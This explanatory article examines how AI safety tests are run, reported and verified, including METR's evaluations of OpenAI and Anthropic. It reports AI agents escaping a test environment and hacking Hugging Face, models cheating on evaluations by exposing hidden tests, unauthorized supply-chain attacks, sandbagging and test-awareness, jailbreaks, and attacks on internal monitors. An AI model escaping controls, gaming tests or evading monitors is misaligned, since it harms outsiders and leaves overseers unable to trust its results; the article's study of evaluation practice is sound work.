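# Which AI safety tests companies should publish, and who should verify them

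## What AI safety tests are and who runs them

AI safety tests are structured attempts to find out what harm an AI model could do or tends to do, either on its own or when people use it. Companies such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google and Meta run them on their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Testers typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The developer then fixes what it can, tests again, and decides whether to release the model. The companies also mostly decide for themselves what to test, what to publish and who may check it.

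### Kinds of test

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers push it to do its best. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly assessed how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could carry out cyberattacks, and found that it trailed the leading closed models from the United States. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. It includes building a good harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during the test. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, recommends in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that testers use every available means, including extra training, and that they work from a specific threat, such as a criminal with ordinary customer access, rather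 than an adversary with unlimited resources. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that even with good elicitation, the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that could happen.

An uplift study estimates how much a model adds to what a person could already do. Researchers give one group access to a frontier model and another group only a web search, set both the same task, and compare the results. The Frontier Model Forum's example of such a task is a set of laboratory steps relevant to making a pathogen.

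A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do unprompted, such as deceiving its user or cheating on a task. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Ability and inclination are separate in principle, since a model may be able to hack a bank and never try, but in practice they get mixed up in the same test. The institute had found in July that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a tester who misses the cheating will mistake the score for a measure of skill.

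Safeguard tests examine the protections around a model. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block them, and safeguard testers try to get past both. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested several providers' safeguards using widely accessible jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer what it should refuse. The tests covered offensive hacking and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Robustness varied substantially between providers and between subjects, and several frontier models fell short of a standard that FAR.AI calls minimal. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* summarises somewhat more encouraging results from two years of testing by the British institute. Its testers could still get around the protections of every system, but a general-purpose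 jailbreak that had once taken them minutes to find now took much longer. The useful result of a safeguard test is therefore often how much effort it takes to get past the protections, rather than a pass or fail.

Security tests check whether a company can protect its models and computer systems from outside thieves and, increasingly, from its own AI agents, which are models that carry out many steps of work without a person directing each one. A team at the AI Security Institute, for example, has attacked the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch for misbehaviour, to see what they would miss. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR assessed the risks from agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examining the companies' monitoring as well as the models' abilities and inclinations. It concluded, in the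 words of METR's *Progress Report* (2026), that these agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR did not claim that such a deployment had taken place.

In the remaining kind of check, a reviewer examines whether a company keeps its own rules or promises, without running any new experiment on a model. For instance, the six companies that signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026 aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A board committee is still part of the company. The check is an audit when an outsider does it against stated criteria. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes something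 close to an audit, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify each of a developer's specific safety claims.

### When companies test, and where the results appear

Companies can test a model during training, before their own staff and agents start using it, before they release it to customers, and while it is on the market. Outsiders have usually tested at the third of these stages. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, they often worked on the final version shortly before its public release. However, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys companies' safety practices, that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (copies saved before the model was finished) as well as the launch candidates.

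The order of the tests also matters for technical reasons. The Frontier Model Forum advises running capability evaluations after the main training but before the company adds safeguards, when the model is most powerful. METR (2026) accordingly received a "railfree" version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final one for its evaluation. Safeguard tests come later, and the Forum advises companies to repeat them whenever they change the training data or safeguards, train the model further, or give it a new tool.

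Testing before internal use has become more urgent because companies use new models in their own research, sometimes long before release. Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks may arise in this period, because a model that works against its developers could interfere with the training of its successor, and a test just before release would come too late. After release, anyone can test the public version. The AI Security Institute tests leading systems before and after release.

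The results appear in three main kinds of company document:

- A system card accompanies a model at release and reports the company's tests and safeguards. Details of how the company reached its results can be scant, NPR found.
- A risk report is a company's written argument, with evidence, that the risk from its models is acceptably low. (METR's Frontier Risk Report is a different thing despite its name, since an outside evaluator wrote it.)
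- A safety framework contains the company's rules: which risks it tests for, and what it does when a model reaches a threshold.

Safety tests depend on the company's safety framework, which sets out what testers should look for but can leave much undecided. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's framework in which the company names certain capability thresholds and promises to monitor other capabilities for which "the exact Capability Threshold and the Required Safeguards are not clear at present". Anthropic would settle those in a later version. The company was therefore still writing part of the standard it would be tested against, though one can defend this as honesty about an immature science.

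Some outside evaluators also publish their full reports on their own websites, while the findings of others appear only in a few paragraphs of the company's system card.

### Who does the testing

The companies' own teams test the models first, since they have the earliest access and know most about how the company trained them. Outside testers bring specialised knowledge and different ideas about what might go wrong. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about the capabilities and safeguards of the company's models, protect against its blind spots, and make the risks more transparent.

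The field outside the companies is small, a few dozen organisations worldwide by the estimate of Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for government-recognised private verifiers. The names that recur most often are these:

- METR measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks on their own, and reviews the risks from agents inside the companies.
- Apollo Research tests for scheming, i.e., models covertly working against their developers in pursuit of goals the developers did not intend.
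- Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, studies how models behave, including how they change their behaviour depending on who seems to be asking.
- Redwood Research, also a non-profit, works on the risk that people lose control of AI systems.
- SecureBio, a non-profit, tests what models can do in biology.
- Goodfire, a company, analyses models during training to find faults in them.
- Accenture, the consulting firm, has an agreement to place evaluators inside Anthropic.

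University researchers test models too, without belonging to any evaluation organisation.

The UK has the largest of the government institutes described here. Its AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before their release. The American counterpart is in the Commerce Department. It has changed its name more than once and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, by November 2026 CAISSI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally. The nearest equivalent in the EU is the European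 Commission's AI Office, which is more a regulator than a laboratory and supervises how companies apply the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models.

### Why the dispute sharpened in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be separate had shared an unsanctioned message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they found a way to cheat on their hacking test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept the cheat. By September Anthropic had disclosed four hacking incidents involving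 its own models. Testing itself had become a source of harm, at a stage of development that most outside evaluators never saw. The heads of several companies responded by promising to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories, an idea that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put forward on 12 September. The US government preferred voluntary measures. In August it completed a framework under which companies could submit models for tests of their hacking ability (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026), and the White House accord followed in September. California instead sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its tests. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory has identified the same problem, which its critics could also cite as a reason for outside checks.

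### Publishing, checking and choosing

The debate over AI safety tests mixes three questions: what companies must publish, who checks it, and who chooses what to test. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration handles all three for cars in the United States. It crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. No single body has that role for AI, and each question can have a different answer.

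When a company publishes a detailed system card, readers may have only its word that the tests went as described. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol as an outside evaluator, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it was published. The US government helped choose the tests in the framework for testing hacking ability, but had not released the document as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

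Proposals for reform also tend to answer only some of these questions. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people, calls for several independent evaluators at each company, with full control over what they write. This mainly concerns checking and publishing. It would also give evaluators more say over what gets examined, but would not by itself settle which tests a company has to pass before releasing a model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be, which would give legislators part of the choice. Logan Koepke of the civil rights non-profit Upturn asked in the Associated Press report what government testers would have left to do if companies hire their own evaluators. The accord's signatories have agreed to hire external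 auditors by the end of 2026, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor what they do.

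## What a published test report must contain

A published test report is useful if a competent outsider can judge from it whether the result supports the claim. The report has to explain what the testers did and what result would have changed their conclusion. It does not have to let the outsider repeat the test, since some tests need a private version of the model or contain questions that would be unsafe to publish.

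Two documents give the most practical advice on what a test report should contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, based on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria and a three-page template, and it applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. STREAM covers only reporting, so a badly designed test can still meet the standard if the company describes it fully. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is advice for outside evaluators, written mainly for tests of AI agents. OpenAI advises them to report their claim, the tasks, the exact system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods, and how they checked for distortions such as cheating.

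OpenAI's list doesn't include a human baseline, a threshold or a decision. STREAM's doesn't cover cheating, which is less of a problem with written questions than with agents that can tamper with the test. Neither list covers propensity evaluations. OpenAI leaves those to later work, partly because a harness that supports longer tasks may also change how a model misbehaves.

### The claim and the system tested

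A report must state what kind of claim its score supports, because readers may otherwise assume the wrong one. OpenAI separates claims about the most a model can do, how models compare under equal conditions, and whether safeguards withstand a given attack. A fair comparison needs the same harness and budget for every model, even if that setup suits some of them badly. Readers who treat the scores of those poorly suited models as their full ability will underestimate them.

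A test report must identify the version of the model tested, because different versions can share a name. In August 2026 OpenAI put a new GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT while its coding tool, Codex, kept the July version. The system card, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), labels the two versions by month. Without those labels, a reader could easily apply METR's June findings to a model that METR had never tested.

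A report must also state the settings used for each test. OpenAI ran the safety tests in that card at the lowest reasoning effort, which is what most users get, and the capability tests at the highest. It describes the capability results as an "upper bound" in the introduction and as a "lower bound" later. Both can be true, because better prompting or extra training may produce stronger results than the highest available setting. But a reader who stops at the introduction will wrongly conclude that the results show the most the model can do.

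A report must also say which safeguards were on during each test. A model that refuses a question about a pathogen gets no credit for it, even if it knows the answer. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a company that reports only on the protected version makes its model look less dangerous than it would be once someone finds a jailbreak. Safeguard tests can mislead in the other direction if they leave out some of the protections. The jailbreak test in the August card leaves out the classifiers (separate programs that screen for harmful content) that protect the product in normal use. OpenAI explains that the test therefore measures one layer of its defences, but a reader who missed that explanation would think the product easier to break than it is.

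### Harness, effort and budget

In OpenAI's simulated hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 did better when the testing harness used compaction, which preserves relevant information as a session grows long. Without compaction, testers would have attributed a weakness in their own software to the model.

An AI agent is a model plus a harness, so a system card for the model does not show how the agent will behave. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that researchers identified 13 agents with a very high degree of autonomy, and that the developers of only four had disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

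Budget has a similar effect. It is usually counted in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. When the AI Security Institute raised the budget in a hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. OpenAI cites this result and concludes that a score measured while performance is still rising describes performance at that budget and should not be called the limit of the model's ability. OpenAI has a commercial interest in setups that show its models at their best, but the institute does not, and its result supports the same point.

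OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. A hack that works one time in fifty is still useful to a criminal who can pay for fifty attempts. For safeguard tests, the report should state how much effort the attackers put in and what tools they used. The institute's testers used Codex to build a harness that automatically applied one jailbreak across a series of hacking requests. A test limited to prompts typed by hand would not have shown how far that jailbreak could go.

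### Comparisons, questions and sample size

A score of 60% on a virology test means little until the reader knows how virologists score on it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three system cards from spring 2025. Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When the researchers added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of one test than the model did, and a good report would include that caveat.

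Changing a test's format can hide progress. OpenAI gave its o3 model a version of SecureBio's virology test with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio later ran both models on its recommended version, which requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably become too easy to separate the two models. SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation when OpenAI released the o3 card, so there is little reason to think OpenAI was concealing progress. OpenAI's August 2026 card uses the harder version.

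Readers also need to see a sample question, especially when the test is private. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included results from 33 unpublished questions on bioweapons. As Reed and colleagues point out, nobody outside the company could tell whether the questions asked the model to recall facts or to plan, which are very different abilities. They suggest printing one question with the dangerous details removed.

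The number of questions matters because small tests give noisy results. A score of 50% on 33 questions has a sampling margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. On 350 questions, the size of the virology test in the August card, the margin is about 5 points. The number of runs also matters, because the same model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Without both numbers, readers can't tell whether a difference between two models is real or due to luck.

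### Cheating, and METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on a single scoring decision. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. METR gives the model a set of software tasks, each with an estimate of how long a skilled person would need, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. A time horizon of ten hours therefore means that the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person ten hours, not that the model itself works for ten hours.

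GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often, as far as METR could detect, than any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same runs:

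| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

None of these ways to score cheating is clearly right. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for breaking the test, and puts the estimate far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Excluding the cheating removed all the data on several of the long tasks that provide most of the information about a model this capable. The remaining data could not rule out a time horizon of 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

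METR therefore did not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. Even under its usual rule, the interval runs from less than a day's work to a full working week. METR also believes that how often a model cheats can depend on the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks, not only on the model itself. All three estimates depend on METR having caught the cheating.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach the highest risk level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this largely on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion may well be correct, but readers should treat it as an informed judgement rather than a measurement. They can do so only because METR published all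 three estimates, in a post that OpenAI had the right to approve. If METR had followed its usual rule and published only the estimate of 11.3 hours, the figure would have looked much firmer than it was.

The same problem affected the earlier GPT-5.4. METR's first estimate for that model was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 after human reviewers removed the successes that came from cheating.

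Cheating is one of several things that can distort a score. OpenAI also asks evaluators to check for contamination (the model has seen the answers in training or can look them up), tasks that are impossible or wrongly marked, and sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by letting it know that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these runs its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). A report that left out this suspicion would have overstated the evidence that the model doesn't sandbag.

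### Thresholds and decisions

Under STREAM, a report should state in advance which results would establish a dangerous capability and which would rule it out. Otherwise, testers can see the score first and then decide that it is acceptable. None of the three cards that Reed and colleagues examined stated these conditions concretely. Anthropic came closest, with a public threshold for each benchmark, but it did not explain how it would combine the results into an overall verdict.

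Companies can reasonably argue that the science is young, tests go wrong in unexpected ways, and a rigid rule could force a decision that nobody believes in. Reed and colleagues accept this and make a weaker proposal, that companies publish an indicative set of results that would signal higher risk and revise it openly when there is reason to. Companies could still use their judgement, but outsiders would notice when they had changed the criteria.

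Companies' safety frameworks often do not supply the missing thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

The report should end with what the company did about the results. In the August card, the new GPT-5.6 Sol passed OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of four biology tests, so OpenAI treated it as capable of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats and kept the corresponding safeguards. The model also did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI released it anyway, saying it had seen no such decline in online trials, and promised to keep monitoring. If OpenAI had not published the result and its reasoning, nobody outside the company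 would have known about this decision or been able to dispute it.

McCaslin and colleagues would also have companies report how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone seriously disagreed with the interpretation. Companies may find this information harder to publish, but it would help readers judge how much thought went into a conclusion reached under commercial pressure.

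### What companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) is the broadest count of what companies publish. A team led by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, on topics from training data to whistleblower policies. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the team compiled the other six from public documents. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest the results.

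The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM reached 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14. The average had been 58 the year before, but the team had rewritten most of the indicators and kept only nine unchanged, so the drop is weak evidence that companies have become more secretive. (The team did find some that had stopped disclosing things they used to disclose.) The indicators on testing are more informative than the total:

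| What the company disclosed about its main model | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Tests of its capabilities | 12 |
| Risk thresholds | 7 |
| Names of outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Tests of its risks, published at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
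| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Wan and colleagues attribute the gap between what companies disclose about capabilities and about risks to the companies' incentives. Good capability scores help to sell a model, while published risks could help someone sue. Their standard for repeatable tests is strict, and a company may have good reason not to meet it when the subject is dangerous. The index measures only disclosure, so IBM's score of 95 means that it documents its models thoroughly, not that they are safer than other companies' models.

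Reed and colleagues looked at fewer companies in more depth. For most of the tests, two analysts independently compared the reporting with the STREAM criteria, then settled disagreements in a group and sent their findings to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one of the three cards, and another eight were met only in part. No card met the remaining seven, which included sample questions and full details of elicitation. The best-reported tests in the o3 and Claude cards at least partly met about half of the criteria that applied to them, and the best in the Gemini card about a quarter. Many of these gaps would be easy to fix, since each company left out details that another had published. Reed and colleagues chose these cards because they were among the most detailed of their time, so the rest of the industry was presumably doing worse.

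*Audit Cards* (2025) reviewed existing evaluation reports and found that most omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

These reviews cover models from 2025 or earlier. The most recent one, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), uses evidence up to June 2026 on nine companies, which a panel of seven experts graded in six areas. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. The panel credited the top three with documenting their elicitation, including tests on versions of their models that do not refuse requests, but found Google DeepMind's reporting less detailed. It also found that no company had run an uplift study on the model under review, and that almost none had arranged a truly independent review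 of its tests. One panellist complained that the companies do not discuss how they choose which risks to test for.

The grades are weaker evidence than the Stanford counts because the panellists had no fixed weights for the indicators, and some indicators cover what companies do rather than what they publish. Still, the two reviews used different methods a year apart, and both found that a few companies reported a good deal about their tests while many others reported very little.

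### Whether anyone would read the reports

One can object that fuller reports would add pages that few people read and nobody can check. Companies write system cards to commercial deadlines, and a long checklist is easy to fill with stock phrases. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the scoring sheet behind OpenAI's result in the index, the scorers gave OpenAI no point for writing that its data processing "includes rigorous filtering to maintain data quality", because the sentence contained no substantive information. The same sentence appears in OpenAI's August 2026 system card. Detail can also make a false claim more convincing. McCaslin and colleagues themselves cite Volkswagen, which manipulated both the emissions tests of its diesel cars and the resulting data.

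Length is the weaker part of this objection, because most of the missing information is short. The number of questions, the experts' score and whether the safeguards were on take about a sentence each, and METR fitted its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol into one paragraph. A company could report these items on a standard form like STREAM's and put the rest in an appendix.

A report does not need many readers to be useful. SecureBio's retest and three attentive researchers were enough to show that the o3 card had missed a real improvement in virology. Software is also making reports easier to read through. When Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search the documents of six companies, it found relevant information that the human team had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information that the humans had found on 8. Experts still had to remove its mistakes. *Evaluation Cards*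 (2026) describes a system that collects published results so that people can compare how completely companies report them. The system covers only results that reach its database, and it does not determine whether a given score is safe enough.

The worry about checking is harder to answer, because a complete report can still be false. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. A careful reader can sometimes find an inconsistency. In the biology section of the August card, OpenAI writes that the new models passed the thresholds on neither of the two tests for its highest risk level, but the table below lists three such tests. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a test without a threshold or a slip in the text. A reader can ask about the discrepancy, but only someone with access to OpenAI's records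 could confirm the answer.

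## Which tests should be public and what may be withheld

Some of the information that makes a test report convincing could also do harm. A full account of a successful jailbreak helps readers judge a safeguard test, but it also lets criminals repeat the jailbreak. Companies mostly decide for themselves what to withhold. If they published by default, they would release every safety test and cut only the parts that would cause a harm they could name.

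### The case for publishing by default

The case for publication has three premises: people outside the companies bear part of the risk, they cannot judge it without evidence, and disclosure usually does less harm than keeping them uninformed.

Outsiders bear part of the risk. Hugging Face took no part in OpenAI's hacking test, but OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Bearing a risk does not by itself entitle people to the documents, however. People who live beside a chemical plant have a right to protection from explosions, and a competent inspector who reads the plant's records may protect them better than a public archive would. The risk to outsiders therefore supports either publication or an authority that examines the evidence on the public's behalf. Where that authority is weak, as it is in the United States, the public has to rely more on publication. The risk to outsiders has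 little bearing on tests of ordinary quality, such as whether a model makes mistakes in spreadsheets, because customers bear most of the harm and can see the mistakes for themselves.

Outsiders need the evidence behind a company's conclusion as well as the conclusion itself. Anthropic once reported a staff survey suggesting that its Mythos model made employees about four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what the survey question was and how long people had spent answering it. Without that information, readers could not tell whether the figure was a careful estimate or a quick guess. Redwood also wanted Anthropic to state its own view precisely, even if it had to redact some of the reasons.

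A single well-defined figure can be much more useful. Anthropic has publicly reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, and applied several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could get done. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, but they have something definite to disagree about. Most people will never do such a calculation, but they benefit when specialists outside the company can dispute its conclusions in public.

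The claim that disclosure usually does less harm than ignorance is harder to defend. In June 2025 METR proposed that developers share more about their training and about the abilities of their internal models. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR acknowledged that companies could leak competitive information and that having to publish the risks they find gives them a reason not to look. A company could also look worse than its rivals simply because it tests more. Publishing a list of the tests that each company chose not to run would reduce this problem but not remove it, since a test run with little effort also finds very little.

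Companies also have an incentive to keep results secret. An embarrassing result mostly hurts the company if it is published and outsiders if it is withheld, so a company that decides alone will tend to withhold too much, even if everyone involved is honest. However, publishing some information, such as instructions for making a weapon, would plainly hurt outsiders more than withholding it. This supports a presumption in favour of publishing, which a company can overcome for a particular piece of information.

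### Four grounds for withholding

A test report can contain the method, the score, the test questions and an explanation of the result. A good reason to withhold one of these often doesn't apply to the others.

The least controversial things to withhold are details that would help an attacker, such as the wording of a working jailbreak, the code that exploits an unfixed software flaw, or laboratory steps that a model got right. These details are in the test's method or the model's answers, and the score seldom reveals them. Knowing that a model beats most virologists on a test, for example, does not teach anyone virology. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a paper on AI agents that copy themselves to other computers. Its public version gives the agents' success rates at each stage but only part of their design, so other researchers cannot repeat the experiment but still learn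 how serious the problem is.

A score can occasionally help an attacker as well. Criminals could use FAR.AI's comparison of safeguards to decide which provider to try first. However, FAR.AI used widely accessible jailbreaks, so criminals could have learned much the same thing themselves, whereas most customers could not. The danger is greater when a score reveals a new weakness that the company has not yet fixed. This justifies withholding the score, but only until the fix is ready.

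Trade secrecy is usually a weak reason for withholding safety results. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors don't have it. Training methods and the use of computing power can qualify, and a thorough report may have to mention both, but safety scores rarely qualify. Nearly all the companies in the Stanford-led transparency index disclose capability tests, and it is hard to see why a bioweapons score should be a secret if a coding score isn't. A bad score may reduce sales, but it gives competitors nothing to copy. Scores for unreleased models can be trade secrets until release, because competitors could use them to judge how good the next product will be.

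Testers need to keep questions and answer keys private to prevent contamination, since later models may train on any they publish. This risk doesn't justify withholding the score or an account of how they ran the test. They can publish the number of questions, the harness, the budget and the experts' score, along with a sample question they no longer use. Tests of agents are somewhat harder to describe safely, because a model that has read about the scoring software may find it easier to cheat. Testers can reasonably keep the scoring code private while the test is in use, though GPT-5.6 Sol still extracted hidden information from METR's tasks.

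The reason for withholding results that is hardest to assess is the risk of speeding up rivals. If a company discovers how to make AI research go faster and publishes the method, its competitors will go faster too, and everyone will have less time to prepare safeguards. That is a good reason to withhold explanations, such as which techniques worked, how much computing power they needed, and which expected obstacles turned out not to matter, but a poor reason to withhold the overall rate of progress. A competitor that learns Anthropic has doubled its pace may feel pressure to spend more, but it does not learn how to catch up.

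A company that withholds a research technique for public safety also keeps its commercial advantage, so outsiders cannot tell from the redaction which motive mattered more. They can learn something from whether the company will show the material to a regulator, who has no commercial use for it. If competitors already know the technique, keeping it from the public would protect nobody. An evaluator that has worked inside several companies is better placed to judge whether competitors know it than any one of those companies.

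Embarrassment and fear of lawsuits or bad headlines do not justify withholding methods or scores. Publishing them can do the company real harm, but outsiders have an especially strong interest in seeing a result that would help an injured person win in court. A company that expects journalists to misread a number can print a caveat beside it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined whether Anthropic's use of AI in its own research was making its models improve faster. If AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning.

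METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's description of what it saw, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical data on training and efficiency, figures for staff and computing power, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews. The interviews excluded some especially sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant information.

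METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. METR found that Anthropic's progress on this index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval does not capture all the uncertainty. When METR varied its analysis, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had two possible explanations for this gap. The figures for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Some of the staff on the project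 disagreed.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power spent on training had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Employees' own estimates were far higher. In informal Slack polls, they said the best internal model helped them work at up to 12 times their normal speed. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people had answered with little effort and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company equally.

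METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and publish its overall conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data METR had seen.

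METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which carries the report in German. Readers could not weigh that evidence themselves or compare it with evidence from elsewhere, so they had to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thought ideal for such an important question. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. It may, but the competing interpretations METR described are a reason not to assume so.

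Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would disclose commercially sensitive information and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He said this would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right call, but said it was still weighing the pros and cons and promised that it would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

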